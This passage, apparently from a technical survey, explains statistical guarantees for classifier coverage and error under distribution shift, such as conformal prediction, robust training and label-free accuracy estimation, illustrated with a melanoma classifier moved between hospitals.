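The same balls can guide training. Ordinary training looks for the network with the lowest average loss on the source. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the network with the lowest worst-case average over a ball:

minimise over networks h: max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ(y, h(x))].

Distributionally robust training minimises the worst-case loss over a ball of distributions around the training distribution. Apart from sampling error, the minimised value is an upper bound on the loss for every target distribution inside the ball. Group distributionally robust training replaces the ball with a list of known groups.

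For a classifier with error rate ε, the worst-case error in a chi-squared ball is ε + √(χ² ε(1 − ε)), as long as this is below 100%. With A's 5% error and the two-group χ² of 1.78, the worst case is 34%. If every error at A were on an older patient, the error at B would be 25%. The worst case is higher because the ball also contains shifts that increase the weight of the misclassified images more selectively than a shift in age does.

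Under this formula, the worst-case error rises with the ordinary error, so the classifier with the lowest error at A also has the lowest worst-case error. Robust training can choose a different classifier only because networks train on a smoother loss than a count of mistakes, and the worst case of that loss puts more weight on the hardest examples. Those examples may be the patients who will become more common, or they may just be mislabelled. Cauchois and colleagues say the resulting models are often conservative and less accurate, and may not be robust to natural shifts.

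### Small changes to every image

Total variation distance and chi-squared divergence do not depend on how similar two images are. If a new camera setting brightened every image slightly, few of the new images would exactly match an old one, and the total variation distance could be close to 1. The Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, measures how far the data must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other by the shortest route. Some recent extensions of conformal prediction use it, and Chen and Xia's error bound, described earlier, also depends on comparing nearby inputs.

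A simple version works directly with the scores. Suppose the scores of correct answers at B can be paired with those at A so that the average difference is W. If B's score is above q + t, then either A's score is above q or the two differ by more than t. By Markov's inequality, the second event has a probability of at most W/t, so

coverage at B with threshold q + t ≥ coverage at A with threshold q − W/t.

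If W is 0.01, calibrating at 95% and then raising the threshold by 0.2 guarantees 90% at B. This procedure suits small changes to many images. If a fifth of the scores moved by 0.6 and the rest did not change, W would be 0.12, and the same procedure would guarantee only 35%.

The staff can't measure W without labels from B. They could derive a limit from how far the images moved, but only if the correct labels stayed the same and the network's scores could not change abruptly. For large networks, provable limits on how abruptly the scores can change are often too loose to help.

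A perturbation certificate avoids averages altogether. It proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance of a particular image. One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most frequent answer. With two classes and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within a distance of

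σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability of the most frequent answer under noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58.

This distance combines the changes to all pixel values, each of which lies between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so brightening each by b moves the image a distance of √150,528 × b, or 388b. The certificate therefore covers a uniform change of only 0.0015, less than half of one step (0.0039) on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. It protects against tiny changes designed to fool the classifier, but not against a slightly brighter scanner. It also certifies only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

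| Limit on | Shifts inside the ball | Shifts outside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Any change to a small share of cases, including new inputs and changed labels | A slight change to every image |
| Chi-squared divergence | New proportions of existing cases | Any input that never occurs in the source |
| Wasserstein distance | Small movements of many cases or large movements of a few | Large movements of many cases |
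| Change to each image | Any change within the certified distance | Larger changes, such as most new scanners, and changes in the mix of patients |

### Choosing the radius

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they need a radius, which A's data cannot supply. Unlabelled images from B can show that a radius is too small. For example, if a classifier can recognise the new scanner's images and they make up 20% of B's data, the total variation distance is at least 0.2. But unlabelled images cannot show that a radius is large enough, because the relation between image and label may also have changed. A guarantee for an arbitrary radius is mathematically correct, but it may not apply to hospital B.

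Cauchois and colleagues estimate the radius from variation within the source data. Their procedure searches for large subsets of the inputs, such as all cases beyond some point in a given direction, where the prediction sets have poor coverage. It then picks a radius large enough to restore coverage in most or all of the subsets it examines. This protects against future data that resemble a difficult part of the present data. Cauchois and colleagues call the approach well motivated but heuristic. Searching A's images would not reveal anything about the new scanner.

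The radius can also be estimated from past shifts. Suppose hospital A's classifier has moved to 19 other hospitals, each of which has labelled enough images to measure coverage accurately. For each hospital, the staff can calculate the calibration level at A that would have given 90% coverage there, then use the highest of the 19 levels. If the next hospital is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the probability that it needs a higher level is at most 1 in 20. This method applies the rank argument of conformal prediction to hospitals instead of images, and it doesn't require choosing a type of distance.

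The number of past shifts matters more here than the number of images. With only three earlier hospitals, the next one could need a higher level than all three with a probability of up to 1 in 4. Tabak and colleagues' camera-trap network lost between 6 and 46 percentage points of accuracy on three of its four outside collections. A limit based on those three would have failed on the fourth, from Missouri, where the network lost 60 points.

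The next shift may also be unlike any earlier one. The tree models in Lee's experiments lost at most 2 points of coverage in 2018 and 2019, but up to 77 during the pandemic. A radius based on the earlier years would have been far too small.

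## What can be guaranteed if correct answers arrive after deployment?

If Hospital B's staff learn correct answers after deployment, for example from biopsies, they can enlarge the prediction sets after misses and shrink them after hits, or they can label a sample of B's images and use it to set new thresholds. Neither method requires them to guess the size of the shift in advance or assume anything else about how B differs from A.

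### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the requested coverage after every round. Let α be the intended miss rate, here 10%, and α_t the miss rate requested for patient t. The threshold for that patient is the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores. When the correct answer arrives, err_t is 1 if the prediction set missed it and 0 if the set contained it. The next level is

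α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and so makes the next set larger, while a hit raises the level by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every answer, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty.

The proof of the coverage bound has two steps:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each change is smaller than γ, so the level could fall below −γ only from a value that was already negative. But at a negative level the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the level must rise. The same argument works at the upper end, where an empty set always misses.
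2. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ × (αT − number of misses). The first step limits the left-hand side, so

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

The proof makes no assumption about the data. The images could come from any mixture of scanners, or an adversary could choose them.

If the level starts at 0.1, the bound is 0.905/(0.005T), which is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000. This bound limits how far the miss rate can fall below the intended 10%. The limit on excess misses is much tighter. The level can fall by only 0.105 before it reaches −γ, so the number of misses can never exceed a tenth of the rounds by more than 0.105/0.005 = 21. Coverage is therefore at least 87.9% after 1,000 patients and 89.8% after 10,000.

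Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility, using scores from the previous 1,250 trading days. They present results for four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if it missed at random 10% of the time, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The method also worked well on the other eight.

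### What the long-run average leaves out

A system could ignore the images and return "melanoma or benign" for nine of every ten patients and an empty set for the tenth. After T patients, its miss rate would always be within 1/T of 10%, which is closer than the adaptive method guarantees.

The adaptive method can do much the same. Suppose the correct answers for a new scanner's images all have higher scores than any calibration image, and the staff never update the calibration scores. The first 23 sets miss the correct answer. The level is then negative, and after that the method returns both answers about nine times out of ten and misses the rest of the time. Adding recent scores to the calibration set, as in the stock experiment, would give the method a chance to find a useful threshold.

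The guarantee doesn't apply to any particular moment either. The method could cover 1,800 patients in a row, raising the level to 1, and then miss the next 200, and average coverage would still be exactly 90%. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it also doesn't protect any particular class. If melanomas make up 10% of B's cases, the 1,021 misses that the bound allows in 10,000 patients could include all of the roughly 1,000 melanomas.

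### Changing the step size

With a larger step, the method reacts faster to a shift, but the level fluctuates more. The best step size depends on how quickly the data change, which B's staff don't know. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) address this by running several copies of the method with different step sizes and learning which to follow.

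Let b_t be the highest miss rate the staff could have requested without missing patient t's correct answer. For a 90% target, a copy's loss is 0.9 times the difference between its requested miss rate and b_t if it requested more than b_t, and 0.1 times the difference if it requested less. The procedure reduces each copy's weight exponentially with its loss, then redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among the copies. It picks one copy's requested miss rate at random, with probability proportional to the copy's weight. The redistribution lets a copy with a large step regain weight soon after a sudden change, even if it had high losses for years before.

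This method has a guarantee for every time window of a chosen length, but the guarantee depends on how much the best level changes within the window. Bastani and colleagues had warned that the original method may reach its average by alternating between sets that are too large and sets that are too small. Gibbs and Candès found no sign of this problem in their experiments.

A constant step causes such swings even without distribution shift. In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) study a version that moves the threshold itself up after a miss and down after a hit. They prove that for independent data from one distribution and a fixed network, a constant step makes the true coverage reach both 0% and 100% infinitely often. Chance eventually produces a run of hits long enough to push the threshold below every possible score, and a run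 of misses long enough to push it above them all.

Their remedy is to shrink the step over time, for example in proportion to t^−0.6. On stable data the threshold then converges to the correct one. For scores between 0 and 1, a nonincreasing step η_t and any sequence of data,

|misses/T − α| ≤ (1 + η_1) / (η_T T).

With η_t = t^−0.6, the limit after 10,000 rounds is 5 percentage points. But small steps slow the response to a shift. After a million rounds, raising the threshold by 0.2 would take about 890 misses in a row. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest resetting the step to a larger value when a shift seems likely, and they prove that the long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the step does not decay too quickly.

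### The cost of enforcing the average

In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study how much of this instability is unavoidable. They consider every method whose miss rate stays within κT^−β of the target after any number of rounds T, for any data. A larger β means a stricter constraint. They compare these methods with an oracle that knows the distribution of stable data and has exactly 90% coverage for each new patient, given the past. They measure disagreement as the number of rounds in which only one of the two prediction sets contains the correct answer.

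The smallest disagreement that a method can guarantee grows like √T for β up to 1/2 and like T^β above that. The change comes at 1/2 because even the oracle's misses vary by chance, like coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(0.09T), or 30 misses after 10,000 rounds. The constraint allows a deviation of κT^(1−β) misses, which grows faster than the chance variation when β is below 1/2, so the method rarely has to intervene. When β is above 1/2, the allowance grows more slowly than the chance variation, and the method must repeatedly force hits or misses that the oracle would not have produced.

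The table uses κ = 1 and T = 10,000. The last two columns leave out constant factors, so they compare growth rates and do not predict exact counts.

| β | Allowed deviation in misses | Smallest possible disagreement | Disagreement of the adaptive method with shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |

A simple method achieves the best rate. It runs ordinary split conformal prediction on all past data and tracks the running total of misses. It returns every possible answer if another miss would break the upper limit, an empty set if another hit would break the lower limit, and the unchanged prediction set otherwise. In simulations with 500 repetitions of 250,000 rounds, disagreement grew at about the predicted rates, and faster for the adaptive method.

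This optimality result applies only to data that never shift, which seriously limits its value for hospital B. After a shift, the method might meet its constraint mainly by returning both answers or neither. Gui and colleagues list keeping the sets informative under drift as an open problem.

### Late, missing and wrong answers

The classifier may see many more patients before a biopsy result arrives. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ rounds splits the adaptive method into τ separate sequences, each of which updates once every τ rounds. With a delay of five, patient 6's level depends on the result for patient 1, patient 7's on the result for patient 2, and so on.

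A delay of 50 patients creates 50 sequences, each of which can have 21 excess misses, for a total of 1,050. The guaranteed coverage after 10,000 patients is therefore only 79.5%. In practice, the harm from a delay also depends on how long past errors remain informative. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to that length of time explained performance well for one simple kind of time series but less well for two others.

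Some correct answers never arrive. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so they may not find out that the classifier missed a melanoma. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the case where the system learns the correct answer only if its prediction set contained it. In *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026), the system can't track every pending case, so it also has to choose which to follow up.

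Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that nobody ever checks a prediction set the system has issued. In each round the system either returns a set or asks for the correct label. It asks at random, so the labelled cases are representative of the whole sequence, and it uses them to estimate how each candidate threshold would have performed. Over T rounds, it asks for labels in a fraction of about T^(−1/3) of them, and its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most a multiple of T^(−1/3). With 20 candidate thresholds, the shortfall is at most 21 percentage points for 10,000 patients, with labels for 4.6% of them, and at most 4.5 points for a million patients, with labels for 1%. These shortfalls count each request for a label as a miss.

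The answers that arrive after deployment can themselves be wrong, which is harder to notice. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies hit-or-miss signals that may be false. The adaptive method controls the recorded miss rate, so if the records counted half of all misses as hits, the recorded rate would settle at its 10% target while the true rate was 20%.

### Auditing with a labelled sample

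B's staff could instead label a sample of B's images and keep the resulting thresholds fixed. This supplies the information that unlabelled images cannot. Han and colleagues give an audit procedure that guarantees the coverage of every class at once. For K classes, a miss rate of α and confidence 1 − δ, it works as follows:

1. Collect independent labelled examples of each class from the target, and calculate the nonconformity score of each correct answer.
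2. Divide the permitted failure probability among the classes, which gives each one δ/(2K).
3. For a class with m examples, find the smallest rank k such that a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with probability at most δ/(2K).
4. Use the k-th smallest score as that class's threshold. If no rank is high enough, make the threshold infinite, so that every set includes the class.

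Even a threshold set at the highest of m scores from a class gives less than 90% coverage with probability 0.9^m. A finite threshold is possible only if this probability is at most δ/(2K), where K is the number of classes and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The audit therefore needs at least 57 labelled examples per class, since 0.9^56 ≈ 0.00274 and 0.9^57 ≈ 0.00246.

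Hospital B has two classes and needs 42 of each. If melanomas make up 10% of its cases, the staff would have to label an average of 420 randomly chosen images to find 42 melanomas. At A's rate of 2% they would need 2,100. More labels bring the threshold closer to the best one:

| Labelled melanomas | Threshold for "melanoma" | Average coverage of melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| 41 or fewer | Infinite | 100% |
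| 42 | Highest score | 97.7% |
| 100 | 97th lowest score | 96.0% |
| 1,000 | 922nd lowest score | 92.1% |

Han and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed per class grows like (log K)/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the permitted error in the thresholds. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. The log K factor arises because the thresholds must be accurate for all the classes at once. They also prove that no method that sets thresholds for each class and fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case.

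Rare classes can require more labels than this formula suggests. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, each of which needed 91 examples for a finite threshold. They drew 345 × 91 labels at random from a population in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. On average, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses target labels to find where the network fails. The method trains a second model on one part of the labelled sample to predict whether the network's answer is correct. If the network answers "benign" and the second model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for "benign" and 30% for "melanoma". Ordinary split conformal prediction then uses the rest of the sample to set a threshold. This guarantees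 average coverage even if the second model is poor. Another version also guarantees coverage for images grouped by the second model's estimate of the network's reliability.

They tested the method on tumour images from a network's original hospital, with 10% from another hospital mixed in, and between 200 and 2,000 labels. Standard recalibration reached 90% on average but fell short on images where the network was unreliable. The audited versions improved coverage there with sets of similar average size. (Zhou and colleagues estimated each image's reliability from its 50 nearest neighbours, so these groups are approximate.)

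With only 200 labels from B, about 20 of them melanomas, Han and colleagues' procedure would add "melanoma" to every set. Zhou and colleagues' method could return smaller sets from the same labels, but it could miss most melanomas without violating its guarantees.

### Alarms for a further shift

An audit's guarantee covers B's images as they were when the staff drew the sample, and it may fail if B later buys another scanner. The staff can watch for such changes with a sequential test of exchangeability, whose result they can check after every new labelled image.

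The test gives each image a p-value, which is the share of images so far, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, a theorem that *Betting on Moments* (2026) credits to Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. *WATCH* (2025) describes the rest of the test as betting. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets against evenly spread p-values at fair odds. For example, the capital grows by half if the next p-value is at most 0.5 and shrinks by half otherwise. Under exchangeability the expected capital stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that raising an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

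Suppose a new scanner raises the scores so that 80% of p-values are at most 0.5. The capital then grows by about 20% per image and typically reaches 100 after about 25 images. But if the shift comes after 100 ordinary images, the bets will already have lost almost all the capital, and the alarm will come about 100 images after the shift. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews versions that avoid this extra delay, the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures. They limit how often false alarms occur rather than the probability of ever raising one.

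These tests can raise an alarm over a harmless change and miss a harmful one. If every image since the start of monitoring comes from the new scanner, the images are exchangeable, so the capital doesn't grow. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates this failure in simulations. Even when the shift came shortly after monitoring began, only a small fraction of the tests detected a change that reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

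B's staff could instead bet on misses, doubling the capital after each miss and multiplying it by 8/9 after each hit. This bet is fair if 10% of the sets miss. At a true miss rate of 20%, the capital would typically reach 100 after about 104 labelled patients, and at 30%, after about 37. The test does not respond to shifts that leave coverage intact, and it works even if the shift was there from the first day.

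### Errors that cannot be undone

If the sets miss 20% of correct answers, they will have missed about 21 by the time such an alarm sounds. The adaptive method can miss the correct answer for 23 patients in a row before it returns both answers, and for many more if results arrive late. It compensates by enlarging the sets of later patients, which restores the average miss rate but doesn't help someone whose melanoma went untreated.

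The staff can reduce the early harm by starting the level at a more cautious 0 instead of 0.1. The total number of misses can then never exceed a tenth of the patients so far by more than one, provided that each result arrives before the next patient. However, most of the first 200 or so sets are likely to be larger than necessary. A long run of hits still raises the level, so a later shift can cause many misses in a row.

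## Can unlabeled data from the new setting reveal how often a model errs?

Hospital B may wait weeks for biopsy results, but it has unlabelled images from the first day. The two-worlds argument shows that these images cannot reliably bound the classifier's error rate without a further assumption. Researchers have therefore looked for assumptions that real shifts tend to satisfy. Most of the resulting methods estimate the error rate, and a few bound it.

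### Accuracy on the line

Networks that do better on source data often do better on target data too, and the relationship can be very regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their source and target accuracies. For many shifts, the models lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

The function Φ⁻¹, which also appeared in the formula for randomised smoothing, spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard test set of small photographs. With these values, a network with 95% accuracy on the original test set would have about 88% on the new one, and a network with 90% would have about 81%.

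In Miller and colleagues' data, the line explained 99.5% of the variation in transformed target accuracy for CIFAR-10.1 and 98.4% for satellite images taken in later years. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of source data moved models along the line but not off it.

A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs of two classes form normally distributed clouds with standard deviation σ around the points μ and −μ, and a linear classifier decides by the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy satisfies Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift move μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiply the standard deviation by γ. Then

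Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β θ·Δ/(γσ‖θ‖).

With thousands of input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and every linear classifier lies close to the same line. This assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the features the classifier uses. If a shift changes a shortcut that some networks use and others don't, the networks may not lie on the same line.

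The linear relationship disappeared in the experiment closest to hospital B's situation, which used Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images whose target data come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% source accuracy, Miller and colleagues found target accuracies from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, up to 95%. A line also fit poorly when they added random noise to small photographs, explaining only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, as their theory would suggest.

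The correlation between source and target accuracy can even reverse. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which the models with the highest source accuracy did not have the highest target accuracy, and improving target accuracy meant losing some source accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that mislabelled data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce a negative correlation.

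### Estimates from agreement and confidence

Even where the line exists, B's staff would need labels to find a and b. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate them without labels for neural networks. Two networks agree on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so the staff can measure agreement without labels. On shifts where the accuracies lay close to a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks lay on a line with almost the same a and b. Where the accuracies did not follow a line, the agreement rates did not follow one either. This match did not hold for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

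Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 96% of A's images and 90% of B's, and another pair agrees on 90% and 82%. The line through these two points has a = 0.78 and b = −0.08. A's network is 95% accurate at A, so its estimated accuracy at B is 88%. In practice the engineers would fit the line to many pairs. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the network agrees with each of the others on target data. It needs at least three networks, which can be snapshots from a single training run.

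Average thresholded confidence needs only one network. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the network's source accuracy. The share of target images above the same threshold is the estimated target accuracy. If the network is 95% accurate at A, the threshold is the confidence that 95% of A's images exceed. If 91% of B's images exceed it, the estimated error rate at B is 9%. Garg and colleagues report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

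Baek and colleagues compared the two methods. The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy across models, in percentage points.

| Shift | ALine-D | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, small photographs | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2, small photographs | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images, later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camera traps, new locations | 5.0 | 12.1 |
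| Breast tissue, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The agreement rates followed no clear line in the last two rows, which would have warned the engineers. On CIFAR-10.2 they would have had no warning, because the agreement rates fitted a line almost perfectly. However, the slope of that line was 0.839 while the slope for accuracy was 0.768, and the average error was nearly twice the 2 points that Baek and colleagues give as the limit for such cases.

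Agreement also misses errors that the networks share. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns that detectors with the same training data and architecture may make the same mistakes after a shift. If all of A's networks classified every new-scanner image as benign, they would agree perfectly, no matter how many showed melanomas.

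Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy because networks can remain confident when they are wrong. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured how well twelve label-free scores tracked a model's accuracy over many test sets. For one image classifier, thresholded confidence explained 98% of the variation in accuracy over one collection of degraded photographs, but only 41% over another. When they used the same score to rank models by accuracy, the rank correlation was 0.99 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.11 on Camelyon17.

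The nuclear norm, which was the best score overall in their comparison, is higher when predictions are confident and spread over many classes. It had a rank correlation of 0.77 on Camelyon17. Converting the score into an error rate still requires calibrating it on labelled test sets from other shifts. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, and at hospital A, melanomas are only about 2% as common as benign lesions.

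Zang and colleagues try to correct overconfidence by comparing the network's predicted probabilities with the class frequencies in the training data. A larger mismatch gives a higher error estimate. The method worked better than other label-free methods on their radar data, but its estimate can be wrong when class frequencies change (label shift). If melanomas rose from 2% to 10% of cases, a perfect and fully confident classifier would have an estimated error of about 8%, the share of cases whose class would have to change to restore the old frequencies.

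### A bound from disagreement

An estimate that is good on average can still be far too optimistic for a particular shift. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) found that earlier methods usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was low. They developed an upper bound on the error, based on a second classifier called the critic.

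Let ε_T(h, h′) be the share of target inputs on which the network h and the critic h′ disagree, and ε_S(h, h′) the corresponding share of source inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

If the critic always gave the correct label y*, every disagreement would be an error by the network. It follows that

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*).

B's staff can't calculate Δ(h, y*), but they can calculate the discrepancy for any actual critic, because disagreement requires no labels. They train a critic to agree with the network on A's images and disagree with it on B's. The method's one assumption is that the resulting discrepancy is at least as large as the true one:

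Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

The theorem states that, under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)).

The hats mark values measured on n_S labelled source images and n_T unlabelled target images, none of which the staff used to train the critic.

The proof substitutes the assumption into the identity above and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the measured terms. Each target image adds 0 or 1/n_T to their sum. A source image can affect both the error count and the disagreement count, so its contribution ranges from −1/n_S to 1/n_S. This range has width 2/n_S, and squaring the width produces the factor of 4. With 10,000 images from each hospital and 95% confidence, the last term is 2.7 percentage points.

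Suppose the critic agrees with the network on all A-like images but contradicts it on 60% of the new scanner's images. These make up 20% of B's images, so the discrepancy is 12% and the bound is

5% + 12% + 2.7% = 19.7%.

Under this assumption, the true error at B is at most 17%, which is 12 percentage points higher than at A. The network may therefore be wrong on up to 65% of the new scanner's images. The assumption rules out the opposite world, in which the network is wrong on all of them.

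Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so the bound is only as credible as the reasons for believing the assumption. Their main reason is that the critic is trained to make the network look bad, whereas nobody chooses the correct labels for that purpose. They restrict the critic to a linear function of the network's internal features or of its per-class output scores. Earlier experiments suggest that linear functions of such features can be quite accurate even after a large shift. The bound is tighter than the Ben-David bound because of this restriction and because it compares critics with one fixed network instead of considering every pair of classifiers.

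The argument fails for networks trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be used to detect target images, by labeling an image "target" whenever the critic and the network disagree on it. With equal numbers of source and target images, this detector is right (1 + Δ)/2 of the time. If training has made the features so similar that no such detector is right more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10%, even if the true error has risen by 40 points.

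### How often the disagreement bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound at 99% confidence on 11 image datasets, using several training methods. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true error, in percentage points, and the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. The last column covers networks trained to make source and target features similar, which the other two columns exclude.

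| Method | Average distance | True error no higher than predicted | Same, for networks trained on similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| Disagreement bound, all features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Disagreement bound, output scores | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| Output scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |

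The bound from output scores failed in about 1 in 90 cases, each time by a small margin. The two estimates in the table underestimated the error in most cases. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to make the earlier estimates more conservative by shifting or rescaling them based on their errors on the other datasets. The adjusted estimates still fell somewhat short of the intended reliability and were farther from the true error than the disagreement bound was.

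The theorem's 99% confidence accounts for chance variation in the samples, but not for the possibility that the assumption is false. The share of cases in the table where the bound held, also 99%, isn't the probability that it holds at hospital B unless B resembles a random draw from these benchmarks.

A small labelled sample can limit the error as tightly as the disagreement bound did on average, without any assumption about how B differs from A. By Hoeffding's inequality, 103 randomly chosen labelled images from B would give a 99% upper confidence limit 15 points above the error observed on those images.

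### When training understates the disagreement

The bound depends on finding a critic with a large discrepancy. Gradient descent can't maximise a count of disagreements, so the critic's training uses a smooth loss instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, the losses in use can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. The discrepancy is then too small, and the bound may be lower than the true error.

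Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's score for the network's answer with the average score of all the other answers, but the critic disagrees if even one other answer scores higher. If an input occurs 1.5 times as often in the target as in the source, disagreeing there increases the discrepancy. With ten classes, however, the critic that minimises the combined training loss still agrees with the network on that input, because the penalty for disagreeing on source data outweighs the reward on target data. This happens for all inputs between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. For K classes the upper end of the range is 2 − 2/K, so with two classes the range is empty, and Hospital B's melanoma classifier would not be affected.

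Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the network's answer. They state that minimising the new combined loss always maximises the true discrepancy in the limit. This claim appears too strong, because the loss doesn't determine how the critic divides the remaining probability. With three classes and an input 1.22 times as common in the target as in the source, the loss is lowest when p is 45%. If the critic splits the other 55% evenly, each of the other answers gets 27.5%, so the critic still agrees with the network where it should disagree.

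The experiments are better evidence for the new loss. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it produced the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time, and its bounds failed less often at most confidence levels. When the researchers altered half of the target images to make the bound fail, the new loss gave the largest discrepancy of three losses every time. A larger discrepancy does not prove that the assumption holds, however. At high confidence levels, the bounds from both losses failed more often than the stated rate. Some of the models in this test had been trained to make source and target features similar, which may explain part of the excess failures.

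### Algorithms that can refuse

The disagreement bound always returns a number. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a classifier or refuses. Let opt be the lowest source error of any classifier in the class H, and let λ be the smallest total of source and target error, as in the Ben-David bound. With high probability, the algorithm must meet two requirements:

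1. If it returns a classifier, the target error is at most opt + λ + ε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance.
2. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it returns a classifier.

Any shift, even a harmless one, may lead the algorithm to return no classifier. When it does return one, the guarantee is useful only if λ is small, which the algorithm can't check without target labels.

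The usual test compares moments, the averages of products of input variables such as x₁, x₁x₂ or x₁²x₃. Suppose each classifier in H has two low-degree polynomials that bound its output from below and above, and the average gap between them is small on source data. If source and target moments match, each polynomial has nearly the same average on both, so the gap is also small on target data. The classifier's average output lies between the polynomials' averages, so it can't change much either. A similar argument limits how much the classifier's rate of disagreement with the returned classifier can change.

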